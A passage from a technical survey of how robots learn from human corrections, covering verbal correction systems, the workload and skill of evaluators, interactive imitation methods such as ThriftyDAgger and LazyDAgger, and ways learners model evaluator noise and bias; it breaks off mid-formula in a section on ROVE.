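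A longer test shows that a robot can take a good path even when it is missing a feature the user cares about. When a phone lies next to the laptop, a robot that avoids only the laptop also avoids the phone, so the user has no reason to correct it until someone removes the laptop. Satisfaction with one path, like silence during a run, is therefore weak evidence that the robot has learned what the user wants.

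Twelve participants, five of them new to robots, typed corrections while watching a simulated arm. They rated FLEX significantly better at understanding their intent than two simpler methods, but not significantly easier to use. The researchers told them which preference to teach and showed them the target path, so the study did not test whether people can put their own preferences into words.

FLEX relies on the language model's knowledge of common preferences, so it may generalise wrongly for someone with unusual ones. It also ignores degree, so "Stay even further away from the laptop" does not change the weights, although a push in the same direction would change them under the method of Bajcsy and colleagues.

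### Corrections that apply once or always

A robot that remembers corrections has to decide how long each one lasts. "Further left" usually applies to a single path, while "keep away from the laptop" probably still applies tomorrow. Sharma and colleagues' system decides by the type of correction, so intermediate goals expire when the robot reaches them, while constraints on distance and speed remain in force. This works badly if someone says "slower" only because the robot is carrying a cup past a laptop, since the robot will then carry the cup slowly the rest of the way.

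DROC leaves more of the decision to the language model. It stores lessons under the task they came from but can always retrieve the robot's limits and the user's preferences.

If the robot forgets a lasting rule, the person has to repeat the correction, but if it keeps a temporary request, it may behave strangely much later, when nobody remembers the cause. In the FLEX test, an early, mistaken instruction to "Go near the bowl" distorted the arm's path in a later scene until the user said to ignore the bowl. *TellOnce* (2026), a method for coding agents, creates no lasting rule when the scope of a correction is unclear.

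People can read a written skill and delete it if it is wrong, but a mistaken correction that OLAF has trained into a neural network is much harder to find and remove.

### Whether words make correction easy for anyone

Correcting a robot in words requires no special controls or physical strength, so it is plausible that anyone could do it, but the evidence from ordinary users is limited.

| Method | Who gave the corrections |
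|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues' planner | Templates supplied the training sentences; no user study |
| DROC | Three of the researchers, for corrections to movements |
| OLAF | One computer science student with no robotics experience |
| CorrectVLA | The researchers |
| ARCHITECT | Six participants with a real arm; an expert in the eight-task comparison |
| FLEX | Twelve participants with a simulated arm; prepared sentences in the other tests |

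The studies of OLAF, ARCHITECT and FLEX show that people can phrase useful corrections without knowing how the system works. None of the studies in the table had the same people correct the same mistakes both in words and by hand, so they cannot show which is easier.

A correction such as "move left" can be ambiguous, because "left" could mean the robot's left, the speaker's left or the left side of an object. Zha and colleagues observed that people tend to speak relative to the object, so "move forward a bit" while opening a drawer means towards the drawer. DROC uses the language model to choose the frame of reference. Vision-language-action models often use the wrong frame when they follow instructions. In Kwon and colleagues' tests, for example, a robot asked for the middle bowl in a row took the one in the middle of the camera image.

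Words for size are also vague. DROC interprets "a little bit" relative to the size of the object, while CorrectVLA uses a fixed range for each word. Within the range for "more", the largest adjustment is 60% bigger than the smallest. CorrectVLA also needs precise timing. One of the researchers' corrections applied only from 2.6 to 2.8 seconds into the attempt, which an ordinary user might find hard to specify.

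How much this imprecision matters depends on what the robot can do with the correction. CorrectVLA could not fold a shirt because brief adjustments could not supply the plan it lacked, but ARCHITECT folded a cloth into a triangle in 80% of trials after verbal corrections to its program. When a robot can sense contact with a shelf, "until it touches" is precise enough. Words are less suitable for movements that need constant adjustment and have no signal like contact to guide them, since the robot may have moved on before the person finishes speaking.

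A correction given in words can also be false. Someone may tell the robot that a closed drawer is already open, and a planner that accepts this will remove the step of opening it. According to *Knowing When to Yield*, earlier systems for correcting robots in words typically treat what the person says as valid without checking it.

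## What a correction costs the evaluator

Casper and colleagues call corrections "relatively high effort", and a method that reduces one kind of effort can increase another. In the cup example, a correction can require five kinds of effort from the evaluator.

| Cost | In the cup example | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Watching | Following the arm in case it heads for the laptop | Total time the robot runs under supervision |
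| Deciding | Judging whether the cup will clear the laptop, and when to let go | Workload ratings, reaction time on a second task |
| Switching attention | Leaving other work and finding out what the arm is doing | Number of interventions or handovers, performance on the other work |
| Acting | Steering the cup around the laptop | Minutes or steps of human control |
| Bodily strain | Holding the arm against its motors | Force or torque, ratings of physical demand |

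Deciding when to correct is the part of the evaluator's work that is easiest to overlook. *Sequentially Teaching Sequential Tasks (ST)²* (2025) compared teaching a robot a long task in one piece with teaching it step by step. With the one-piece method, people could correct part of the motion and leave the rest, but non-experts found it hard to judge when to start and stop. They therefore kept correcting until the end of the task, which added minutes of steering. Five of the 16 participants mentioned this difficulty in their comments.

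Many studies measure workload with NASA-TLX, a questionnaire that normally has six ratings, but they adapt it in different ways. *How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026) uses five ratings, each on a scale from 1 to 7, while *ThriftyDAgger* uses only mental demand and frustration, each on a scale from 1 to 5. These differences make scores hard to compare across studies.

### Compared with answering questions

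The most direct figures on physical effort come from *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, October 2026), in which 12 people taught a simulated arm to carry coffee by choosing the better of two paths. Merker, Walker and Bobu compared these people's workload ratings with those of 12 others who had guided a real arm by hand in their earlier study, *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026). In both studies, the robot first told people which feature it was unsure about.

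| Average NASA-TLX rating | Answering questions | Guiding the arm | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical demand | 3.8 | 31.7 | 0.002 |
| Overall workload | 17.4 | 24.2 | 0.21 |
| Overall workload without physical demand | 20.1 | 22.7 | 0.66 |

Choosing between paths was clearly less physically demanding than giving demonstrations, and there was no evidence that it was more mentally demanding. But with two separate groups of 12, a moderate difference in mental workload could easily have gone unnoticed. The groups also did different amounts of teaching before each questionnaire. One group answered 20 questions, while the other gave six demonstrations of about 17 seconds each, plus three for practice.

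Merker and colleagues call the hand-guided movements "corrective", but they were demonstrations to address a gap in earlier teaching. People moved the arm through the whole task instead of changing a path it had produced. A brief push on a moving arm might take less effort because it is shorter, or more because the arm resists. The comparison therefore supports the claim that hand-guiding is more physical than answering questions, but does not measure the effort of an ordinary correction.

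### Compared with demonstrations

In a larger study, *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans* (2021), Koppol, Admoni and Simmons compared four kinds of feedback: demonstrations, thumbs up or down, comparisons, and a group they call "evaluating", which includes corrections. Half of the 144 participants taught a simulated lunar lander and half labelled images.

In both tasks, participants rated evaluating as the most mentally demanding, most frustrating and hardest to use kind of feedback, and it took them the longest. Demonstrations were among the easiest, although they allow far more possible responses than comparisons do. With the lander, comparisons took longer than demonstrations. Koppol and colleagues suggest that people do not consider every possible path when they demonstrate one.

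This is at best indirect evidence that corrections are high effort, even relative to demonstrations, because nobody in the study gave one. In the lander task, participants used a slider to mark the best part of a video, and in the image task they selected the parts of a picture that best justified a caption. Neither task asked them to supply better behaviour. Marking the best part of a flight may be harder than fixing an obvious mistake, because it requires judging every part against the others.

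The measures of mental load also conflicted. Participants pressed a key whenever a circle turned pink, and slower reactions were supposed to indicate a higher load. In the image task, they reacted fastest while evaluating, even though they rated evaluating the hardest. Koppol and colleagues suggest that slower tasks may have given people more chances to look at the circle.

The controls can affect the evaluator's workload as much as the kind of feedback does. *DexDirect* (2026) compared hand-guiding an arm with two systems for controlling it remotely. Hand-guiding took more physical work, but its average workload rating was 2.01, compared with 3.08 and 3.81 for the remote systems. Mental demand was 1.77 with hand-guiding and 3.19 with the better remote system, while frustration was 1.47 and 2.79. These ratings were for full demonstrations, but operators often use similar remote controls for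 takeovers. A short takeover with awkward controls could therefore be more tiring than a longer demonstration by hand.

### Effort for the information gained

A correction that takes three times as long as a comparison is a better use of time if the robot learns more than three times as much from it. One way to measure how much the robot learns is in bits, where one bit is the information in a reliable answer to a question with two equally likely answers.

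A comparison between two paths therefore carries at most one bit, and usually less because people make mistakes. If the evaluator picks the better path 73% of the time, as in the earlier example with β = 1, each answer carries about 0.16 bits. At 95%, it carries about 0.7 bits.

A correction has a much higher ceiling. If the person changes i steps of a path, choosing from A possible actions each time, Koppol and colleagues count the possible responses as

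Aⁱ

A person who changes three steps, with four possible actions at each, could give 64 different responses, or 6 bits, before counting the choice of which steps to change. But most of those responses would be absurd, so ruling them out teaches the robot little about what the person wants. Under the formal definition of a correction, the robot learns only one comparison, that the new path is better than the old one.

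A learner can get more from a correction by making stronger assumptions. Mehta and Losey assume the corrected path is better than many slightly altered versions of it, while Wang and Fitzgerald obtain 30 labels by comparing matched points on two paths. All 30 labels come from one decision, so they provide less information than 30 separate answers would.

How much a robot learns from a comparison depends on the question as well as the answer. The robot in the October 2026 study kept its estimates for features that earlier demonstrations had covered well, discarded the rest, and asked about whatever was most uncertain. In simulation, this raised the learned reward by 13% after five questions and 11% after ten, compared with a standard method that also chose informative questions. With corrections, the person chooses what to teach, so the robot does not have to find a good question. But people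 can only correct mistakes they see.

*Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (2025) describes how a robot can choose between asking for a preference or a demonstration by weighing the expected information against the burden on the person. The researchers had to tune a scale factor to make the two comparable. None of the workload studies above provides the measurements needed to weigh corrections fairly against comparisons.

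### Whether watching counts as work

Suppose an operator watches a robot for 60 minutes and steers it for six of them. Compared with an hour of full demonstrations, the corrections take a tenth of the operator's time if only steering counts, but they save no time if watching counts too.

Some of the published savings in human effort depend on how the operator's time is counted. Hu and colleagues' data budget for RaC, a method that teaches robots to recover and try again, excludes episodes without a takeover and counts episodes with one at full length, including the part the operator only watched. The budget therefore omits more work as the robot improves. If the robot completes three-quarters of its runs unaided and all runs are the same length, operators spend four hours for every hour counted.

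RaC's five hours of shirt-hanging data include the initial demonstrations and early rounds in which the robot often failed, so the real total was probably less than four times as high. Even 20 hours would be well below the estimated 89 hours for ALOHA Unleashed, but the ratio would fall from about 18 to about 4.5. Doubling RaC's hours would be enough to eliminate its twofold saving over full demonstrations on the same robot. The comparison with HG-DAgger is less affected, since both methods need someone to watch.

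Expert Intervention Learning reports 311 steps of expert driving, and Predictive Preference Learning reports 2,900 steps of human control. These counts also leave out the time people spent watching. HIL-SERL's reported training times of one to six hours are closer to the total time an evaluator spends, because they include the robot's practice as well as the corrections.

Watching a robot without correcting it also produces data, because a learner can treat the lack of correction as approval. This works only if the person was paying attention. If the robot runs unsupervised and asks for help when necessary, the person saves time, but the periods without help no longer show that anyone found its behaviour acceptable. It is therefore hard to combine learning from a lack of correction with letting people look away, both of which reduce effort.

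### Fewer but longer takeovers

If people don't have to watch, interruptions become a larger part of the cost. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, calculate the burden on the operator as

B = L × C + D

where C is the number of times control passes between person and robot, D is the number of actions the person takes, and L is the time needed for each switch, measured in actions. Ten takeovers of two actions each cost 20L + 20, since each one involves two switches. Two takeovers of ten actions each cost 4L + 20. If a switch takes as long as five actions, the totals are 120 and 40, although the person steers for the same amount of time. The formula charges nothing for watching, so it suits only robots that ask for help by themselves.

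LazyDAgger builds on SafeDAgger, which gives the person control when it predicts that their action would differ too much from the robot's. SafeDAgger returns control to the robot as soon as the predicted difference is small enough, so the robot may soon need help again. LazyDAgger instead compares the person's actual action with the one the robot would have chosen, and requires closer agreement before returning control. During training, it also adds random errors to the person's actions so that the person demonstrates what to do in a wider range of states.

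In three simulated walking and running tasks, with a trained policy in place of the human operator, LazyDAgger reduced the number of switches between robot and operator control by 79%, 56% and 46%. On the first task, the total burden on the operator was lower no matter how quick the switches were. On the other two, it was lower only if a switch took longer than 4.3 and 7.6 actions, respectively, because LazyDAgger's longer takeovers required more steering.

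A person helped a real robot smooth, align and fold a piece of fabric by showing it on a screen where to grasp and pull. Ten attempts with SafeDAgger's rule for asking for help involved 53 switches and 34 human actions, but only two succeeded. Ten attempts with LazyDAgger's rule involved 21 switches and 43 actions, and eight succeeded. If a switch takes L times as long as an action, the two rules require equal work when 53L + 34 = 21L + 43, or L = 0.28, so LazyDAgger was less work even if a switch took only a third as long as an action. If a switch took as long as an action, each success required effort equal to about 44 actions with SafeDAgger and eight with LazyDAgger. The robot did not learn during this test, so the result covers the effort of helping it finish a task, not the effort of teaching it.

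### Robots that ask for help

A robot that asks for help has to recognise when it needs it. *ThriftyDAgger* uses two signals:

- **Novelty:** the robot has five policy networks, each trained on a different sample of the operator's data. If they disagree strongly about what to do, the state is probably unfamiliar.
- **Risk:** another network estimates the chance of completing the task from the current state, and risk is one minus that estimate. This can reveal a difficult state that the robot has often visited, such as a ring just above the peg it has to fit over.

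The operator chooses roughly how often the robot may ask for help. If the target is 1% of steps and the robot has visited 5,000 states, it sets each signal's threshold at the level that 50 of those states exceeded, and asks for help if either signal is above its threshold. The operator keeps control until their actions are close to what the robot would do and the risk is below the median for the states the robot has visited.

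When a single robot learned to place a ring over a peg, whether HG-DAgger or ThriftyDAgger took less effort from the operator depended on what counted as effort. Over 10,000 training steps, the operator steered for 1,705 steps with HG-DAgger and 4,153 with ThriftyDAgger, but with HG-DAgger they also had to watch the other 8,295 steps. If every step that needs attention counts, ThriftyDAgger required less than half as much work, before allowing for interruptions. It interrupted the operator 84 times, so each interruption could have taken up to about 70 extra steps of attention before HG-DAgger required less work.

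These figures are in steps, however, not minutes. The simulator paused for each of the operator's key presses, so a step spent steering may have taken much longer than a step spent watching. In minutes, the difference could be smaller or even favour HG-DAgger.

After training with ThriftyDAgger, the robot succeeded without help in 73% of tests, compared with 57% after training with HG-DAgger. On a block-stacking task, the success rates were 52% with ThriftyDAgger and 56% with HG-DAgger, although the operator had steered more with ThriftyDAgger.

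In a study that measured time directly, ten participants each supervised three simulated robots doing the ring task. With the three methods in which robots request help, participants played a card-matching game until a chime signaled that a robot needed help. With HG-DAgger, they had to watch all three robots and did not play the game.

| Average per participant | HG-DAgger | SafeDAgger | LazyDAgger | ThriftyDAgger |
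|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks the robots completed | 5.1 | 3.0 | 5.1 | 9.2 |
| Takeovers | 10.6 | 22.1 | 10.0 | 7.9 |
| Time spent steering | 533 s | 448 s | 415 s | 365 s |
| Total time for the session | 793 s | 613 s | 610 s | 626 s |
| Pairs of cards found | Did not play | 17.7 | 20.9 | 33.0 |

ThriftyDAgger reduced steering time by 31% compared with HG-DAgger. Participants could never look away with HG-DAgger, so if all 793 seconds count as work, the reduction is 54%. Part of that difference is because the computer took longer to display three robots at once.

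Participants reported significantly more mental demand and frustration with HG-DAgger and SafeDAgger than with the other two methods. With HG-DAgger, their only job was to keep track of three robots, which was apparently harder than alternating between robots and a card game. With SafeDAgger, they complained that the robots kept interrupting the game for help in similar situations.

Having robots ask for help also makes it practical for one person to supervise more of them. If each robot needs the operator 5% of the time, one operator could in principle serve 20, but only if switching took no time and requests never overlapped. Even in the study with three robots, some had to wait their turn. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) therefore measures the "return on human effort" for a whole fleet and treats the choice of which robot to help as part of the learning problem. With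 100 simulated robots, its best method achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the alternatives. The paper also reports a test with four real robot arms and two remote operators.

### Robots that explain what they are unsure of

A robot can also reduce the work of deciding what to teach. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (May 2026) assumes that people are consistent about the aspects of a task they attend to. If a cup stays upright in every demonstration but passes a laptop at very different distances, the person may not have been thinking about the laptop. The robot then says it is unsure what distance to keep from the laptop and asks for more demonstrations.

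Twelve people tried three versions with a real robot arm. In one, the robot asked for demonstrations without explanation. In another, it first showed the path it would take, and in the third, it named the feature it was unsure about. Participants knew all the aims of the task in advance, and the robot always named the correct feature.

| | No guidance | Robot showed its path | Robot named the feature |
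|---|---|---|---|
| Average change in learned reward | −0.018 | −0.016 | +0.021 |
| Workload | 28.1 | 28.3 | 25.6 |
| Time per demonstration | 17.3 s | 14.6 s | 16.6 s |

Only the explanations improved the learned reward, and the difference from each of the other versions was significant. But the improvement depended on how the robot used the demonstrations. After an explanation, it assumed people had concentrated on the named feature and gave that feature more weight when learning from the new demonstrations. Without this weighting, the average change after an explanation was −0.017. When the researchers applied the weighting to all three versions, the differences between them were no longer significant.

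The explanations affected what people taught. Participants mostly reported emphasising the named feature, and they became less consistent about the others. When they saw only the robot's path, they often misidentified the feature it had failed to learn. Explanations therefore seem to make demonstrations more informative mainly because the robot then has information about what each person was trying to show.

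They did not make teaching significantly easier. Workload and time per demonstration were similar in all three versions, probably because people still had to move the same arm through the same task. In the October 2026 study, by contrast, explanations significantly reduced the workload of choosing between paths (p = 0.002). Choosing between paths consists mostly of looking, so telling people what to look for removes more of the work.

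Five participants preferred the explanations, five preferred to see the robot's path, and two preferred no guidance. One who liked to see the path said it was easier to make the "smallest perturbation to an existing trajectory", which is close to the definition of a correction. Merker and colleagues expect explanations to save effort by reducing the number of demonstrations a robot needs. Their study could not test this with people because everyone had to give three demonstrations per task, whether or not the robot still needed them.

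## How evaluator skill changes the signal, and how learners allow for it

Casper and colleagues warn that corrections depend on the skill of the evaluator, and correcting a robot takes at least three separate abilities. In the cup example, the evaluator has to notice that the cup is heading for the laptop, know which path would be better, and move the arm along that path. Someone who knows where the cup should go may still struggle with the remote controls. *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* (Schmittle, Choudhury and Srinivasa, 2021) cites a user study in which people's skill at assembling parts by hand had almost no correlation with their skill at guiding a robot arm through the same task.

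Evaluators damage the data in different ways depending on which ability they lack. Those who are slow to notice mistakes correct them late and give no feedback during some of the robot's failures. Those who don't know what would be better aim for the wrong result. Those who handle the controls badly aim for the right result but add hesitations and detours. Poor judgement does the most harm to RLIF, while poor handling of the controls does the most harm to a policy that imitates takeovers.

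### How good a correction has to be

Schmittle and colleagues give a condition under which a robot can learn from imperfect corrections. Let C(a) be the cost of an action by the person's own standards, a_r the robot's action, a_h the corrected action and a* the best possible one. The condition is

C(a_r) − C(a_h) ≥ α · (C(a_r) − C(a*))

Every correction achieves at least a share α of the possible improvement, where α is above 0 and at most 1. If the robot's action costs 10 and the best action costs nothing, an α of 0.5 means the corrected action costs at most 5. Under some further assumptions, the robot's total extra cost over T rounds grows no faster than √T/α. The limit on the average extra cost per round is then proportional to 1/(α√T), so if α is halved, the robot needs four times as many rounds for the same guarantee. Nobody can calculate α for a real person, because C is what the robot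 is trying to learn. Schmittle and colleagues tested their method with programmed teachers.

The condition still helps distinguish habits that only slow learning from those that can teach the robot something false. Suppose the cup should pass 10 centimetres from the laptop, and cost is the distance from that ideal. A cautious evaluator who always moves the cup half of the remaining way satisfies the condition with α at 0.5, and repeated corrections bring the path closer to 10 centimetres. An evaluator who always aims for 6 centimetres, perhaps because they can't reach any further, helps at first. But if the robot's path is at 9 centimetres, their correction increases the error from 1 centimetre to 4, so no positive α satisfies the condition.

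### Random error and consistent bias

Learners usually allow for an imperfect evaluator by lowering the rationality coefficient, β. This works for random errors but not for systematic ones, such as always steering late or leaving too little room.

To see why, let θ be the clearance that the person wants and x the clearance that they give the cup in one correction. If the reward falls with the square of the distance from θ, the noisily rational model becomes

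P(x | θ) ∝ exp(−β(x − θ)²)

For a robot with no prior opinion about θ, the best estimate after n corrections is the average of the x values, whatever β is. The coefficient only affects how sure the robot is of this estimate, which has a standard deviation of 1/√(2βn). Averaging removes random error but leaves bias untouched. If the person's corrections are off by b on average and vary around that average with standard deviation σ, the expected squared error of the estimate is

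b² + σ²/n

The table applies this to two evaluators who both want a clearance of 10 centimetres.

| Evaluator | Average clearance given | Standard deviation | Typical error after 1 correction | Typical error after 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic | 10 cm | 4 cm | 4.0 cm | 0.8 cm |
| Always too close | 6 cm | 1 cm | 4.1 cm | 4.0 cm |

The two evaluators are about equally inaccurate on a single correction, so a robot that estimated β from a task with a known answer would give both nearly the same low value. After 25 corrections, it would estimate that the erratic evaluator wants about 10 centimetres and the other about 6, each give or take 0.8. The second estimate is almost five standard deviations from the truth.

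Estimating β is still worthwhile. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* describes a calibration phase in which people give feedback according to a reward function that the robot already knows. The robot then picks the β that makes their choices most likely. In simulated navigation tasks where the simulated person was very noisy, 20 pieces of calibration feedback were enough for the robot to learn rewards better than with the common default of β = 1. Calibration also helped with several consistent biases. A low β cannot correct a bias, but it stops the robot from becoming certain after two or three corrections.

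Overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. If a person picks an option whose reward is one unit below the best, the model gives that choice a probability of at most e^(−β) under the true reward function. This limit is 37% when β is 1 and 1.8% when β is 4, so at a high β a single mistake can lead the learner to almost rule out the true reward function. In the cup example, the same small push raised the robot's belief to 0.73 at β = 4 but only 0.55 at β = 1, and a mistaken push would also shift the belief more at the higher β.

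*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), which deals with preferences between language models' outputs, varies β from one judgement to the next so that judgements likely to reflect a bias count for less. This should help if only some judgements are biased. If an evaluator steers late every time, lowering the weight of all their corrections does not change their average.

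Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, trace the problem to an assumption about time. In the usual model, a person's next action depends only on the current state, so their past mistakes say nothing about their future ones. They give the example of someone who has three routes to work and has taken route A for four days, although route B is shorter. The model still predicts route B for the fifth day. Laidlaw and Dragan instead assign a probability to each policy π that the person might be following:

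P(π) ∝ exp(β · J(π))

where J(π) is the policy's expected total reward. Each observed action then shifts belief towards the policies that would have produced it. Suppose one evaluator in ten habitually steers late, doing so 90% of the time, while the others are late 10% of the time. After three late corrections in a row, the probability that this evaluator has the habit is 0.1 × 0.9³ / (0.1 × 0.9³ + 0.9 × 0.1³), or about 99%.

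In the cooking game Overcooked, this model predicted real people's actions far better than the usual one, and about as well as an imitation model that needed much more human data. But Laidlaw and Dragan assumed that the reward function was known. A robot that is still learning what people want can't easily tell whether someone takes route A out of habit or because they like it.

*Human irrationality* (2021) found that a robot that knows a person's bias can learn more from that person than from a perfectly rational one, because the person's mistakes also depend on what they want. It also found that wrongly assuming the person is rational can leave the robot worse off than if it had learned nothing.

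### What experienced operators do differently

In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, had 27 people supervise a simulated tracked robot as it explored four tunnels. In each tunnel, the robot ran into trouble at a point the researchers had chosen. Participants could intervene once per tunnel by placing a waypoint, which gave the robot a position and a direction to head for. The robot drove itself, so the study tested whether people could notice a problem and find a better course, but hardly tested their skill with controls. Everyone saw the same recording until they intervened, and the researchers later simulated what each waypoint would have achieved.

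| | 11 novices | 11 intermediate operators | 5 experienced operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Earliest, and less varied than the other groups | Closer to the planned failure | Closer to the planned failure |
| Waypoints | Often pointed the wrong way | Often pointed the wrong way | Pointed away from the trouble, with little variation in position |
| Area explored afterwards | Not significantly different from the robot alone | Significantly more than the robot alone | Significantly more than the robot alone |
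| Average confidence, from 1 to 10 | 7.0 | 4.2 | 6.8 |

Consistency went with skill when people chose where to send the robot, but not when they decided when to step in. The novices were the most consistent group in their timing, yet their help was no better than leaving the robot alone. Experienced operators waited longer because they knew the robot sometimes freed itself. Their waypoints were both consistent and good.

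Asking people how skilled they are would not have helped much either, because novices were about as confident as experienced operators, although only 19 of the 27 participants answered that question. Even experienced operators did not always improve the result. In one tunnel, the robot explored more by itself than after human help, because its only serious mistake came near the end and few people caught it.

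These results are tentative because only five of the operators were experienced. The researchers also grouped participants by self-reported experience and analysed each person's four trials as if they were independent. Their published sums of squares for waypoint position imply that the effect of experience varied between tunnels, although they report no such interaction.

Unlike the CSIRO study, *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (Zhao, Jin and colleagues, 2025) trained a robot on people's interventions. The small test used SiLRI, the paper's method for learning from imperfect takeovers. A skilled operator and an unskilled one each supervised a real arm that was learning to push a T-shaped block into place. The skilled operator needed 99 steps on average to complete an episode, and the unskilled one needed 125.

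After an hour of training, robots that used HG-DAgger, which imitates takeovers, succeeded 63% of the time on average, with a lower confidence bound of 40%. SiLRI held steady at around 74%. This fits the expectation that a learner with a task reward depends less on the operator. But each method had only two training runs, one per operator, so the test can't separate the operators' skill from chance variation between runs. It also measured skill by speed, and did not vary the ability to notice mistakes separately from the ability to fix them.

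### Learning each person's bias

A robot could correct for a person's consistent bias if it had the right answers to some practice tasks. *Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings* (Schrum, Hedlund and Gombolay, 2021) applies this idea in a system called MIND MELD. Each person watches 12 recorded drives in a car simulator and turns a steering wheel as they think the car should turn. A path planner finds the best route to the goal from each point, and a steering controller converts that route into the correct wheel angle, o. The system then compares o with the person's angle, a.

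A neural network learns to predict the difference, d = a − o, between the person's steering angle, a, and the right angle, o. Its inputs are the person's steering around that moment and a short list of numbers, w, that describes their personal style. If someone turns the wheel to 1.0 where 0.6 would be right, d is 0.4, and subtracting it from 1.0 gives the right angle. Late steering is harder to fix because the person may not reach the right angle until a little later. The network therefore processes a stretch of steering both forwards and backwards in time, which means it can correct labels only after a short delay.

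Training minimises the average of

(ŵ − w)² + (d̂ − (a − o))²

where d̂ is the predicted difference. A second network produces ŵ, its guess at the person's style, from the steering and the predicted difference. The first term keeps w informative, since the second network could not recover a style that had no effect on the corrections. For a new person, the system keeps both networks fixed and learns only w from their practice drives.

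In a study with 34 participants, MIND MELD improved the steering labels by 63% on a practice drive held out of training. The learned styles correlated strongly with whether people turned too far or too little (−0.69) and with whether they steered early or late (0.70). They did not correlate significantly with driving or video game experience, or with any of the personality traits measured. A robot would therefore probably learn more about someone's correcting style from a few practice tasks than from a questionnaire, although 34 people are too few to rule out weak correlations.

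MIND MELD measures people's errors against known answers. It relies on people's consistency to predict those errors, not as evidence that they are right. This makes it better suited than a lower β to someone who always steers late. However, the designers have to supply the answers, and each must be the only right one. Schrum and colleagues point out that one driver may prefer a scenic route and another the fastest. If the practice answers assume the fastest route, the system will treat the first driver's preference as an error and remove it.

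The method also assumes that people make the same kinds of errors from one task to the next. This may not hold when the robot changes, because people step in earlier or later depending on how competent the robot seems. Some of the errors may also come from the set-up, since turning the wheel had no effect on the recorded car. Schrum and colleagues had not yet trained a robot on the improved labels, so the 63% applies to the labels, not to how well a robot drives.

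### Following people only where they are consistent

SiLRI, which does not need known answers, imitates the operator closely where they are steady and relies more on the task reward elsewhere. Zhao, Jin and colleagues noticed that the same operator is steady in some parts of a task and erratic in others. When people teleoperated a robot to hang a decorative Chinese knot on a hook, they picked up the knot in much the same way each time but varied a lot in the parts that called for precision.

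A network estimates the operator's average action in each state, h(s), and how much their actions vary, σ(s). The policy π then minimises the loss

L = (−Q(s, π(s)) + λ(s) · ‖π(s) − h(s)‖²) / (1 + λ(s))

where Q is the estimated future reward and λ(s) sets how strongly the policy imitates the operator in that state. The learner raises λ(s) when

‖π(s) − h(s)‖² > 6σ(s) + 0.1

and lowers it otherwise. Each part of an action runs from −1 to 1. If σ is 0.02, the policy can differ from the operator's average by a total distance of 0.47 before λ rises. If σ is 0.2, it can differ by 1.14. The constant 0.1 leaves some freedom even where the operator never varies.

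In a cabinet-opening task, the average λ rose above 1 early in training, so imitation outweighed the reward. It later settled at about 0.3, which gives imitation 23% of the total weight. On the knot task, SiLRI reached a stable 100% success rate after an hour, while HG-DAgger fell to 40% as imperfect takeovers accumulated in its training data. When the robot had to close a rubbish bin, a constant λ of 0.5 gave an equally quick start, but performance dropped later. SiLRI reached 90% success in at most half the time that HIL-SERL needed.

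SiLRI handles consistently wrong operators poorly. If an operator always turns late, σ is small, and the learner pulls the policy towards the late turn. The task reward can't easily override this pull, because λ keeps rising while the policy stays outside the permitted distance. SiLRI therefore follows operators most closely where their errors are hardest to detect. The opposite mistake, treating a good operator as unreliable, matters less. If an operator sometimes passes an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right, σ is large even though neither choice is wrong, and the learner gives the task reward more weight.

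Operators also need some skill in deciding when to help. Zhao, Jin and colleagues found that stepping in at every small error slowed training, so they wrote a procedure for their operators. Under this procedure, operators complete the first three to five episodes themselves, then let the robot explore even after a serious deviation. If the same deviation happens twice in the same place, they intervene earlier the next time. After five failures in a row, they demonstrate the whole task. The researchers concede that nobody can follow these rules strictly while supervising a robot.

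Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *BEE*, apply the same idea to each part of an action separately. An operator may, for instance, be precise about the height of a charger but careless about its rotation, and a single σ for the whole state hides the difference. BEE starts from a vision-language-action model that it does not retrain. For each correction, it stores both the action the model proposed and the action the person took. A second network learns to predict the average difference between the two, along with the variance of that difference for each joint. Adding the average difference to a new proposal gives â, the action the person would probably have chosen. The learner then measures how far the policy's action, a, strays from â:

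ρ = (1/D) · Σ (a_i − â_i)² / σ_i²

where the sum runs over the D parts of the action. The policy maximises reward while trying to keep ρ below 0.3. In a phone-charging task, the spread of the corrections varied about threefold between joints, so the same deviation counts about nine times as much on the steadiest joint as on the most variable one.

BEE averaged a 91.2% success rate on three real tasks and one simulated task, compared with 38.8% for the original model. Zhao, Yan and colleagues also tried a version with one limit per state instead of one per joint. It did as well as BEE at charging the phone, where the original model already succeeded 90% of the time, but far worse at hanging up a packet of snacks, where the original model always failed. This comparison is better evidence for the method than SiLRI's score of zero in the same paper, because SiLRI had to learn from scratch with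 the same small amount of robot data. Imitating the corrections with DAgger reduced the phone-charging success rate from 90% to 63%.

The objection to SiLRI also applies to BEE. If a policy differs from the predicted correction by the same number of standard deviations on every joint, the limit of 0.3 allows a difference of only about half a standard deviation on each. A consistent bias larger than that stays in the policy unless the learner breaks the constraint. An operator might also be steady on a joint only because the controls make it awkward to move.

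Several operators working on the same task could expose some of these biases. If the learner pools their corrections, the total variance is

σ²_total = average of σ²_person + variance of the personal averages

Suppose one operator clears the laptop by 6 centimetres on average and another by 10, each with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre. If they give equal numbers of corrections, the pooled standard deviation is √(1 + 4), or about 2.2 centimetres, so the learner would rely on the corrections less. The learner would still miss any bias that all the operators share, such as one caused by a delay in the controls. Zhao, Yan and colleagues leave multiple operators to future work.

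### Judging takeovers by their results

*ROVE* deals with a case where even skilled operators produce poor data. To take over a humanoid robot with dexterous hands, an operator wears a motion-capture suit and a headset and must first match the robot's pose. In the first moments of a takeover, operators hesitate, pull the hand back or keep struggling with an object that is about to fall. ROVE calls this the adaptation stage and separates it from the recovery that follows.

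The reward is −1 for each step, 0 for success and −500 for failure. The end of the adaptation stage also gets −500, so the learner treats the robot's actions before the takeover, and the operator's first fumbling movements, as leading to failure. A network then learns the value V of each state by minimising

|τ − 1[V̂ < V]| · (V̂ − V)²

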